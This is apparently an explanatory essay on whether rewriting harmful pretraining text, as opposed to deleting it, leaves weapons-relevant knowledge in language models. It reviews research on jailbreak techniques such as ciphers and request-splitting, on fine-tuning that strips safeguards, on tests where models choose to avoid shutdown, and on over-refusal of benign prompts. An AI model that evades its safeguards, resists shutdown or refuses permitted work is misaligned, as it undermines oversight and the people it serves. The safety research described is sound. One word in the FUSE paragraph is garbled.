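# Why recontextualizing text leaves weapons-relevant technical knowledge intact

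## Pretraining data, rewriting and deletion

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text, much of it from the web. A developer who finds a harmful document before training begins can delete it (also called filtering) or rewrite it (also called recontextualization). Rewriting replaces the document with a version that keeps its information and adds warnings, criticism or educational context. People who work on AI safety disagree about which method to use on text that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. Much of the disagreement is about what a model retains from a document after training.

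### How text becomes knowledge and habit

Pretraining repeats one step an enormous number of times. The model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm checks these guesses against the token that really came next, then nudges the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. *PretrainRL* (2026) gives the standard formula for the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

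L(θ) = −E [ Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ) ]

Here xᵢ is the token in position i, θ stands for the parameters, and E averages over the documents in the corpus. A correct token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. The formula has no explicit term for facts, but a model cannot reliably predict the word after "the capital of France is" without storing something that works as a geographical fact, and a large corpus contains many such sentences.

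Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts*, define knowledge as information that a model stores independently of the wording it was trained on. They count reproducing one particular sentence about Paris as memorisation. To test for knowledge, they trained a model on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Every attribute could appear in several sentence templates, and the team held some back for each person, so the test required the model to complete sentences in wording it had not seen used for that person. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. It then stopped improving for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, while it developed the internal circuit that links a name to the facts stored about it. After that, it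 began to attach particular facts to particular names and learned to complete the test sentences. The model was tiny (44 million parameters) and the biographies were far tidier than web text, so the timings will not carry over to a commercial system, but the mechanism probably will because the architecture was a standard one.

As well as facts, web text contains many people and fictional characters who answer questions, refuse requests, lie and give advice. A model that predicts their words well can also imitate them. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters. They suggest that post-training, the shorter stage that follows, draws out and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) gives a similar account, in which the assistant inherits its values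 from fragments of many speakers.

Experiments support this. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and asked each to choose, as an AI assistant, between an acceptable action and a tempting bad one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, roughly 1% of the data, cut that to 9%. Documents about badly behaved systems raised it to 51%, although there was no rise on questions that the synthetic documents had not covered. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the good examples. Adding the good examples only during annealing (also called midtraining), a late stage of pretraining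 on a smaller, higher-quality mix that is often rich in scientific text, gave most of the benefit.

### Why safeguards added later come off

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has no consistent way of answering questions. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on narrower data, and reward it for outputs that people rate well (Bengio, Clare et al., *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Refusals come from this stage. A developer can train the model to decline a request for help with a weapon, but the information needed to answer stays in the parameters, and there are two common ways to extract it.

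One way around a model's refusal is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model comply. An attacker may put the request in cipher, translate it into a language scarce in the training data, or split it into innocent-looking parts. Developers train against the attacks they know of, but new ones appear. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an expert statement of research priorities from July, cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful exploits against 19 production systems. It adds that developers have made jailbreaking much more laborious. Jailbreaks may work partly because refusal training is fairly shallow. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 work by Qi and colleagues in which safety training changed, at best, the first few tokens of a reply.

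The other way is further training, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone can download and retrain their parameters. The developer of such a model cannot make users keep a filter in front of it or recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reviewed earlier attempts to harden models against retraining and concluded that attackers could consistently undo them within several hundred fine-tuning steps. EleutherAI's post summarizing the project adds that attackers may not need dangerous material, because further training on ordinary Wikipedia text broke the post-training safeguards. Jain and colleagues (2023), quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describe fine-tuning as typically adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

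Tamper resistance is how much further training a model withstands before a removed or suppressed ability returns. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured it with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They deleted the most medical fifth of a training corpus, trained models on the rest, then retrained them on biomedical papers until they predicted such papers as well as a model trained on the whole corpus. The largest model, which had about a billion parameters and some 20 billion tokens of pretraining, caught up after 0.10 million tokens of retraining. Adding unlearning, a form of fine-tuning meant to suppress a chosen body of knowledge, to the deletion raised that only to 0.15 million. Interrupting pretraining at regular intervals to push the model away from medical text instead raised it to 2.09 million.

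So the timing of the developer's intervention matters a good deal. The low figure for deletion alone is evidence against the view that deletion is permanent, but it may overstate the problem, because a model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style without recovering many facts.

Some developers already delete material from their pretraining data. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the company filtered its open-weight model's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal and redaction of sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for other individual harms to future training runs. Developers seldom publish how much they removed or what difference it made.

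### One passage, treated each way

Suppose a developer disapproved of strong coffee, and the corpus contained this forum post:

> Sleep is for losers. A hundred grams of coarse-ground coffee goes into a litre of cold water, sits in the fridge for sixteen hours, and gets strained through paper. Two glasses and you're good till dawn.

Rewriting might turn it into this:

> Before exams, some students make strong cold-brew coffee to stay awake. They steep 100 grams of coarse-ground coffee in a litre of cold water in the fridge for sixteen hours, then strain it through paper. Drinking it late in the evening disrupts sleep, and rested students usually do better.

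If a developer deletes the post, the model trains on something else instead. A developer can also delete only part of a document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes filtering individual tokens, which here could mean removing the quantities and the steeping time and leaving the bragging.

A text's framing is its tone, stance, genre, labels, commentary and everything else apart from its technical claims. The rewritten post has new framing throughout but keeps the whole recipe. In a dangerous document, the counterpart of the recipe is the hazardous core, meaning the facts and procedures that would materially help someone cause mass harm, whatever text they appear in. A rewriter could remove the quantities too, but that would be deletion. The dispute is about rewriting that preserves the underlying information, which is what Maini and colleagues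 aimed for when they rewrote harmful web pages on a large scale.

### Three kinds of harmful text

"Harmful text" is a loose label, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating everything under it alike.

Some text, such as slurs, harassment, sexual abuse material and leaked personal details, does harm when a model reproduces it. Other text depicts bad conduct, such as a transcript in which a helper cheerfully assists a fraudster or a story in which an AI deceives its makers. This text may contain nothing obscene or secret, but a model trained on it might learn to behave the same way, and the experiments of Tice and colleagues suggest that this worry has some basis. A third kind of text contains dangerous technical content, such as certain laboratory protocols or detailed accounts of software flaws. It can be courteous, accurate and published in a respectable journal, and its danger lies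 in what a reader could do with it.

Tools built to detect abusive content are poorly suited to finding technical hazards. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) presents a classifier that sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic under five categories of harm, to separate pages about harm from pages that are themselves harmful. Most of its false alarms were pages that only reported on something harmful. Telling the two kinds of page apart depends on the intent behind them, and the methods section of a scientific paper reveals little about intent.

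A document can also belong to more than one kind. An extremist manual, for example, may mix abuse, incitement and instructions, and rewriting it to deal with the abuse and incitement can leave the instructions unchanged.

### Uplift, dual use, knowledge and propensity

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, compared with the other resources they have, such as a search engine, a library or a trained colleague. A model that recites dangerous facts gives little uplift to someone who could easily find them elsewhere. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues list uplift studies among the research priorities for biological and chemical security.

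Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic counts virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics as dual-use domains in its work on storing such knowledge in removable parts of a model. Deleting text on subjects like these makes a model less useful to doctors, network defenders and engineers as well as to attackers.

A model's propensity is its tendency to act in some way, such as complying with a harmful request, while its knowledge is what it could provide if it complied. A model can refuse to give an answer it has learned, or comply and get everything wrong. Attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with in a given test, measures propensity. WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for hazardous knowledge, measures knowledge.

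### Where the positions part

On one view, rewriting is the wrong tool for weapons-relevant text because facts and procedures survive a change of framing. A model trained on rewritten documents may behave better and still know everything the originals contained, and a jailbreak or a little further training can then bring that knowledge out. Deletion, on this view, is at least meant to remove the knowledge itself. EleutherAI's intuition is that even a fully jailbroken model is unlikely to be much help if it is ignorant of the subject.

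Defenders of rewriting, including Maini and colleagues, argue that deletion discards valuable information and leaves a model with no exposure to harmful subjects, so it handles them badly when a user raises them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this objection applies to propensities but not to precise scientific knowledge, which a model gets from a small subset of its training documents.

A third group doubts that deletion is enough. A model can use a document that a person or a search tool gives it, even if it never trained on anything similar, and a capable model may work out the deleted information from the ordinary science that remains in its training data. Deleting enough of that science to prevent this could leave the model of little use to biologists and chemists.

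Experiments can test several of the disputed points. One is whether a warning attached to a claim stops a model from learning the claim. Another is whether paraphrasing blurs technical detail, or whether seeing a fact in several wordings helps the model retain it. It also matters how much of what it takes to make a weapon is written down, as opposed to practical skill and access to materials, and whether the written part is in documents that a filter can recognise or scattered through ordinary research. When developers delete data, the questions are how much dangerous ability the model loses, how much useful science it loses as well, and how hard it is for someone else to restore the ability.

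## The argument that facts survive a change of framing

People who would delete weapons-relevant text, and not rewrite it, rely on a short argument. It divides a document into its technical claims, F, and its framing, S, and it has four premises:

1. F and S are separable, so a writer can change one and leave the other alone.
2. A faithful rewrite replaces S and keeps F, so it carries the same information about F as the original did.
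3. Training on the rewrite rewards a model for storing F.
4. A model that has learned F under one framing can recall it under another.

If all four are true, a model trained on the rewritten text can give the technical content to anyone who gets it to answer, regardless of the warnings around that content in training.

Facts can be separated from framing well when they are measured quantities or sequences of steps, but less well in other cases. For example, the remark that "everyone gets this stage wrong" looks like commentary but is useful to someone attempting the procedure. A rewriter who has to explain why a passage is dangerous may add such remarks, giving the rewrite more technical content than the original. Framing can also reverse a claim, as when a rewrite still describes a method but says it does not work. The experiments on disclaimers address whether models absorb such denials.

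Information theory gives "the same information" an exact meaning. H(F | D) is the uncertainty about F that remains after someone reads document D. If D states F outright, H(F | D) = 0, and H(F | D′) = 0 for any faithful rewrite D′. If a rewrite D′ blurs or omits part of F, H(F | D′) is greater than zero and measures how much the rewrite withholds. The second premise is therefore true by the definition of "faithful", but how faithful real rewrites are is a practical question.

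### A bread recipe, rewritten three ways

Take an invented recipe with seven details worth keeping: five quantities, the order of the steps and a troubleshooting tip.

> Shop bread is for suckers. Mix 500 g of strong flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 3 g of dried yeast. Let the dough rise until it's puffy, shape it, let it rise again, and bake at 230 °C until the crust is dark. If it came out like a brick, you rushed the first rise.

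Here it is as a warning:

> Home baking causes burns every year, and beginners should not attempt this loaf alone. The baker mixes 500 g of strong flour, 350 g of water, 10 g of salt and 3 g of dried yeast, lets the dough rise until puffy, shapes it, lets it rise again and bakes it at 230 °C, which is hot enough to burn skin on contact. A dense loaf usually means the baker hurried the first rise, and hurrying near an oven is dangerous.

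As a conversation between a parent and a child:

> "How does Grandad make bread?" Mia asked. Her father explained that he mixes flour and water with a little salt and yeast, lets the dough puff up, shapes it, lets it puff up again and bakes it in a very hot oven, which Mia must never open herself. She asked why the last loaf had been so heavy. "He rushed the first rise," her father said.

And as a critical essay:

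> The cult of home baking appeals to the vanity of people with time to spare. Its standard loaf takes 500 g of flour, 350 g of water and 10 g of salt, and the mixing, rising, shaping, second rise and baking take up the whole afternoon. When the loaf comes out dense and hard, believers blame themselves and buy more flour.

| Version | Quantities kept | Order of steps | Tip | Details kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
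| Warning | 5 of 5 | yes | yes | 7 of 7 |
| Parent and child | 0 of 5 | yes | yes | 2 of 7 |
| Critical essay | 3 of 5 | yes | no | 4 of 7 |

The change of genre did not cause these losses. If Mia's father had read the quantities off a card, the conversation would have been just as gentle and kept all seven details. Even the essay, the most hostile version, contains most of the dough recipe.

If a reader who knows a little about cooking finds twenty values plausible for each quantity, each missing number leaves ln 20, or about 3.0, units of uncertainty. Counting only the quantities, H(F | D′) is zero for the warning, about 6 for the essay and about 15 for the conversation. The conversation's reader would have a 1 in 3.2 million chance of guessing all five numbers exactly. Bread can be made with rough measurements, so the practical protection is much smaller than that. The details also differ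 in importance. Someone who already owns a cookbook might gain more from the tip, which survived in the conversation, than from all five numbers.

### What training on a rewrite rewards

The loss for a rewritten document splits into a sum over the tokens of the new framing and a sum over the tokens that state F:

L(D′) = −Σ_{i in S′} log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ) − Σ_{i in F} log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

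Rewriting changes the first sum completely, but the second still covers the same facts. In the warning version, "500" still follows "The baker mixes", and failing to predict it still adds to the model's loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over twenty values has a loss of about 3.0 on each quantity (treating each as one token) and 15 on all five. Getting better at predicting sentences about oven safety doesn't reduce that 15. To reduce it, the model has to store the quantities, or something from which it can work them out.

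Rewarding a model for storing a fact does not guarantee that it will. A model may learn little from one mention in an enormous corpus, whether that mention is in the original document or a rewritten one. Rewriting may even help the model learn if it produces several versions of the same passage. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models used a fact more flexibly after varied restatements than after repetitions of one sentence.

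However, the argument has a gap, because every probability in the formula is conditional on the preceding text, which in a rewrite includes the warning. Training therefore teaches the model to assign a high probability to "500" after a paragraph about burns, but the formula does not require it to do so after a bare question about bread. The argument needs its fourth premise to get from the first case to the second.

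### Recalling a fact under a different framing

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested something close to this premise in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They trained one copy of a model with 410 million parameters on a set of facts in five formats, including questions, commands and dialogue, and a second copy on the same facts only as statements. They then trained both copies on new, invented facts, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." Both completed these new statements correctly more than 99% of the time. When prompted for the same capitals with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the first copy answered 97.7% correctly and the second answered none correctly. Training four times as long on the invented facts made no difference.

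So a model can learn a fact and still fail to produce it when the wording of the request changes. The fourth premise is therefore not obvious, but three further results limit how much this finding supports rewriting.

In an experiment by Jang and colleagues, the model had stored the facts even when it failed to give them. When the researchers replaced its internal state just before the answer with the state from a request that worked, accuracy on the list entries rose from zero to 96.3%. The failures depended mainly on the last few words of the request. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage in front made no difference to which requests worked, and most of a document's framing is further from the facts than a few words. However, that passage appeared at test time, so the experiment did not test what a warning does during training. The failures were also easy to fix. Practice on currencies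 raised average accuracy on two unfamiliar kinds of request for capitals from 1.2% to 94.4%, and even practice on capitals with wrong answers raised it to 68.1%. Commercial models get a great deal of practice at answering questions in many forms, so they should suffer much less from this problem, although the experiment used small models and artificial facts.

Wording still matters in more ordinary models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models statements that contradicted what they had memorised. Rephrasing the question alone could change how much a model relied on its memory by up to 80 percentage points.

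Facts can fail to survive a change of language, which is about as drastic as a change of framing can be. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text. They removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the people, places and things the test facts were about, so that the model could not learn those facts from the Persian text. They then asked the model to pick the right answer from a set of close alternatives in Persian. Most of the facts it had learned in English did not carry over. Facts about globally famous subjects transferred better than facts about Persian subjects, which were far rarer in the English data. English and Persian share neither a script nor much vocabulary, so an English warning around an English fact should be a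 far smaller obstacle.

An attacker needs only one framing that retrieves a fact, and can try many. They could question the English-Persian model in English, or ask a model trained on classroom versions of dangerous documents for a lesson. A request for a lesson resembles the text from which the model learned the facts, and it also sounds innocent, so rewriting might make the easiest way to get the information look legitimate. No experiment described here tests that possibility, but a developer who relies on rewriting would want to rule it out.

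In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to tie a model's bad behaviour to a context that users cannot reproduce. They invented a new token, trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AI systems misbehave only where that token appears, and then fine-tuned it on harmful advice with the token in the prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had skipped the explanatory documents. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose, still carried over. But prompts that resembled the training context brought some of the bad behaviour back, and the benefit did not hold up reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters. The method only partly confined a propensity, and it was not tested on facts. A developer would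 need much tighter confinement for a fact that does damage if the model reveals it even once.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that a model can recall a fact in every framing, regardless of the one in which it learned the fact. The argument requires only that a determined user can find some framing in which the model recalls what it learned, and the evidence fits this weaker version reasonably well.

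### Keep the detail or drop it

The strongest form of the argument is a dilemma. A rewrite either keeps a dangerous detail or drops it. If the rewrite keeps the detail, a model can still learn it from the training data. If the rewrite drops it, the protection comes entirely from the omission, and the developer could get the same protection by deleting the detail from the original text without changing the framing. For example, blanking out the five quantities in the original bread recipe would hide as much as the conversation with Mia does.

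The best-performing rewriting prompt that Maini and colleagues published asks the model to retain as much knowledge as possible and eliminate none of the ideas, but also to filter out harmful content at its discretion and make every sentence safe when read in isolation. A careful writer can do all of this with a history lesson, but it is much harder with a laboratory procedure, because a sentence that gives a critical temperature is useful on its own, whatever the surrounding text says.

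Maini and colleagues had abandoned earlier prompts because the results skipped critical details, but the example they chose to illustrate their method also loses details. The original web page describes a postcard of the lynching of three Black people in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about an old picture of "some people hanging from trees", and the exchanges that the team prints omit the town, the year and the number of victims. Those omissions may be sensible when talking to a child, but they mean the rewrite is not faithful in the sense the second premise requires.

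The team rephrased only the pages that scored 1 to 3 on a five-point scale of harm. It turned the most harmful pages, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and into moral lessons based on those dialogues. The dialogues and lessons keep the topic but leave out most of the original content, so they should be grouped with deletion when judging whether knowledge survives.

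Partial deletion may be a good policy. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that removing selected tokens from medical text reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing whole documents, while harming other abilities less. A rewrite that drops the dangerous details might do equally well and leave more readable text. But its developer would then have to judge it as a filter, by the dangerous details it misses. Maini and colleagues prompted their rewriting model to watch for traumatic ideas, propaganda and encouragement of bad behaviour, so it would probably leave in a concentration or a reaction time.

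A defender of rewriting could respond in two ways. The first is to argue that models cannot recall what they learned from rewritten text, but the evidence for that is weak. The second is to argue that rewriting was always meant to make models behave better, not to remove knowledge.

### Knowledge and propensity

The second reply fits well with a hypothesis in *Deep Ignorance* about why some data filters protect models better than others. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text on dual-use biology, and the resulting models lacked that knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it. But Maini and colleagues, and separately Li and colleagues (2025), found that filtering out toxic and generally harmful text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack. When O'Brien's team ran its own attacks on Maini's models, the filtered versions were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning,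 and prompts containing a series of worked examples could defeat them.

O'Brien and colleagues propose an explanation, which is that one kind of filter targeted propensities and the other targeted precise knowledge. Propensities such as toxicity, attempted compliance with harmful requests and adherence to a set of principles don't require precise knowledge. Seeing harmful material might therefore help a model resist bad propensities, but a model that never sees the few documents stating a precise fact won't know it.

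The reasoning is plausible. A model trained without abusive pages can still be abusive using words it learned elsewhere, and examples of abuse with criticism attached may teach it what to avoid. But a model cannot derive an arbitrary measured value from general fluency. On this account, rewriting the framing mainly changes a model's propensities, as intended, while deletion is mainly useful for removing precise facts.

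The argument remains a hypothesis, and O'Brien and colleagues present it as one, using "speculate", "suspect" and "hypothesize". The version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026 keeps the distinction but omits the sentence proposing that filtering can build robust safeguards against unwanted knowledge. The distinction also rests on comparing projects that differed in model size, filters and tests. Some knowledge, such as a general sense of how experiments go wrong, is neither precise nor confined to a few documents, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect that a filter could remove it.

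In one failed experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite dual-use biology papers to contain false information. Training their filtered models on these papers often raised the models' scores on questions about the real subject. The team suspects that biological vocabulary helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions. A higher WMDP score after training on rewritten documents would therefore be weak evidence, by itself, that the facts had survived.

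### A model that knows and refuses

If a model knows something dangerous and always refuses to explain it, the knowledge does no harm. This is the simplest objection to worrying about knowledge at all, and a rough formula shows where it is right:

misuse risk ≈ willingness × knowledge

Willingness here is the chance that the model complies with a harmful request, and knowledge is the share of what the requester needs that the model could supply. Risk is the product of the two, so it is zero if either is zero, and halving either one halves it.

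*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) измеryes similar quantities separately for twelve commercial models on chemical and biological topics: what each model knew, how well it resisted an automated attacker over several turns, and how usable its answers were when it complied. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance, so a knowledge score alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses. But the most resistant models did not give less usable answers when they did comply. The team does not combine the measures because their units differ, and it scores usability only on answers the model gives. The formula above is likewise a way of thinking about the problem and does not provide a measured risk.

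Its two factors are also not equally stable. If a model complied with one harmful request in a hundred and attempts were independent, someone who made a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A company that runs its own model can watch for repeated attempts and close the account. Filters in the surrounding service also block some requests that the model appears to have refused. Jin and colleagues found that such filters silently dropped up to 78.6% of exchanges.

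An open-weight model has none of that protection, and users can retrain it to comply. Its willingness then approaches one, and the risk approaches the level set by its knowledge. Maini and colleagues argue that habits formed in pretraining withstand further training better than habits added later. If so, rewriting slows the rise in willingness, which is a real benefit, but leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

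The same distinction appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats a model's lack of a dangerous capability as a core argument against the need for heightened protections. Once a model has the capability, the developer has to show that specific measures prevent its misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers an assistant that could give meaningful help towards serious harm, so its developer has to show that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. That may be possible for a closed model with good monitoring. A developer who rewrites dangerous documents faithfully and releases the weights can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability, and cannot enforce most of the safeguards needed instead.

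Attackers can also raise the knowledge factor. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered questions about dual-use biology well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. But the attacker has to find that passage first, and the team points out that a person with a search tool good enough to find it could use the tool without the model. An attacker using a model trained on a faithful rewrite doesn't need to find the passage.

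## The case for rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

Maini and colleagues developed rewriting to change how models behave. They argue that post-training redirects or suppresses harmful behaviour without removing it, so the behaviour returns under pressure, a view they sum up as "alignment is not unlearning". They would rather shape what a model learns in the first place, and they compare this to schooling. Parents shield small children from the worst of the world, while older children learn about violence and injustice in a classroom, where a teacher explains what happened and why it was wrong. They believe a model trained only on safe text would be poorly prepared, much as a child raised only on pleasant stories would be poorly prepared for a bully or a swindler.

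But if making a model forget what it learned in pretraining is as hard as the team believes, a developer who does not want a model to know a procedure has a strong reason to keep that procedure out of the pretraining data.

### From web page to training text

The pipeline begins by grading pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, graded a sample from 0 (suitable for everyone, including children) to 5 (hate speech, violent threats or instructions for harmful acts). The team used 10,000 of these grades to train a small classifier. A larger model, Qwen 2.5-7B, independently graded pages using the same written instructions. The team kept the higher of each page's two grades because it preferred false alarms to missed harm. Mild swearing was enough for a 1 and amateur medical advice for a 2, so a page could qualify for rewriting without containing anything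 dangerous.

Maini and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a freely available model from Meta, to rewrite pages graded 1 to 3. They mention 12 prompts and print seven, which ask for a podcast, a textbook chapter, a teacher's script, a TED-style talk, a children's video, a conversation between parent and child, and a conversation between two friends. The intended audience is always middle-school students. Most of the prompts also tell the model to explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive. Each page was rewritten with a randomly chosen prompt, and the output came to about 100 billion tokens.

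The team judged that rewriting would not work for the worst pages, those graded 4 or 5, and turned them into the refusal dialogues and moral lessons described earlier. In each dialogue, the assistant explains why it declines without condemning the user, and suggests an alternative if there is a good one. To add variety, the team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names and occupations.

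The last component is the harmfulness tag, a special token that the team inserted at random at about 5% of positions in passages graded unsafe. The model still trains on these passages and learns to predict the tag near harmful text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag. The team designed the tag to steer what a model writes. Whether such labels also stop a model from learning the labelled text is a separate question.

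### A page of history

Maini and colleagues want rewriting to "preserve essential factual information", and they illustrate this with the web page about the Duluth lynching postcard. The original is website boilerplate, such as an image count and an invitation to register, plus a short caption with no comment beyond the fact that postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs. The rewrite loses the place and date but adds an explanation, with the parent telling the child that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history and connecting them to racism.

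That is a gain because someone who comes across such a postcard most needs to know what a lynching was and why people did it, and the original page explains neither. The Holocaust, the team's other example of knowledge worth keeping, is similar because a model should know both the facts and what they meant.

Both examples are good reasons to rewrite historical text, but neither is technical, so they don't show what the pipeline does with a technical procedure.

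### The fall from 38.8% to 8.4%

The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and named the finished one SafeLM. Locuslab's model card, *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, lists a training run of 600 billion tokens. Before post-training, an ordinary model continued harmful prompts 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After nearly identical post-training, which included examples of refusals, all the models refused almost every harmful request.

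The difference came back when the team fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems. The model pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and SafeLM with 8.4%. Rewriting accounts for only part of this headline gap, since a model trained on all the new text but without the tags complied with 20.0%. Members of the same group later studied how early in pretraining to introduce such text, in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026).

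This result is useful because companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary work, and a safeguard that disappears after some arithmetic training would offer little protection. But a determined attacker would do more than train the model on arithmetic. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) retested SafeLM and found that it refused nearly all direct requests, as its makers had reported. After fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, it complied more than 75% of the time, or more than 60% with SafeBeam switched on, even though the researchers had mixed a few of SafeLM's own post-training examples into the attacker's data.

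They were promoting a rival method, which inserts a short safety verdict after each passage of pretraining text. Under the same attack, their model complied only 7% of the time when the provider controlled the fine-tuning service and the prompt format, but 79.5% of the time without those controls, as with an open-weight model. So neither method made refusals last once an attacker could retrain the model freely.

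Some of SafeLM's low scores may come from refusing too readily. Maini and colleagues tried 300 harmless requests that sounded alarming and found no increase in refusals. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that SafeLM refused 33.2% of benign prompts, about twice the rate of that project's own models. Different post-training lowered this to 17.3%, but SafeLM then complied with more harmful requests.

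### Learning to recognise harm

Maini and colleagues found that training only on pages graded 0 raised the attack success rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. They suggest that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a possible mechanism in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

A language model represents many concepts as directions in its internal state. It has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so some directions overlap, and a developer who suppresses one concept disturbs others. The team measures the overlap for concept i as its entanglement:

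Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the unit-length direction for concept i. An entanglement of zero means a developer could adjust the concept without affecting any other, and an entanglement of one means it lies along the same line as another concept. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. With more examples, their entanglement fell towards the common level of about 0.8. If toxicity behaves in the same way, a model that has seen very little toxic text will have a concept of toxicity that overlaps more with other concepts, and suppressing it will damage those too.

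To test this on language, the team trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25% in steps of five points, and the team trained two models on each mixture. Models trained on 4chan text were better at distinguishing toxic text from harmless text. They also produced more toxic text without intervention, but in most cases that toxicity was much easier to remove. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, for responses to one set of prompts. Steering means shifting the model's internal state away from the toxic direction as it generates text.

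| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Weak steering had the most impressive result. It cut toxicity by two-thirds in the 4chan model and barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Strong steering noticeably damaged that ability. Toxicity after steering was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and rose again at higher proportions. The team warns that other developers would have to find the best proportion for their own models.

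These results support the claim that exposure to bad text can help, but nobody had rewritten the 4chan posts or attached warnings to them, so the experiment does not show that rewriting harmful text is better than leaving it unchanged. The evidence on jailbreaks is also weaker than the evidence on toxicity. Automated attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the steered clean model and 38.5% against the steered 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the 4chan model did no better than the clean one.

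The argument from understanding applies only partly when extended from toxicity to weapons. To refuse a request for help with a weapon, a model has to recognise what the request is about, which requires some acquaintance with the subject but not knowledge of the procedure. A hospital receptionist can likewise recognise a request for a patient's medical file without having read the file. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep general discussion of dangerous subjects in the training data, but a much weaker reason to keep the hazardous technical details.

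*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* takes exposure with commentary further than Maini and colleagues did. The team left harmful documents unaltered and inserted first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, in which the future assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values. In models with 3 billion parameters, adding comments throughout pretraining cut the rate of harmful choices in moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The gain was only about 2 points in smaller models with less training, which gives supporters some reason to expect a larger gain at commercial scale. Models trained with comments also resisted jailbreaks better than both an ordinary model and one trained on filtered data.

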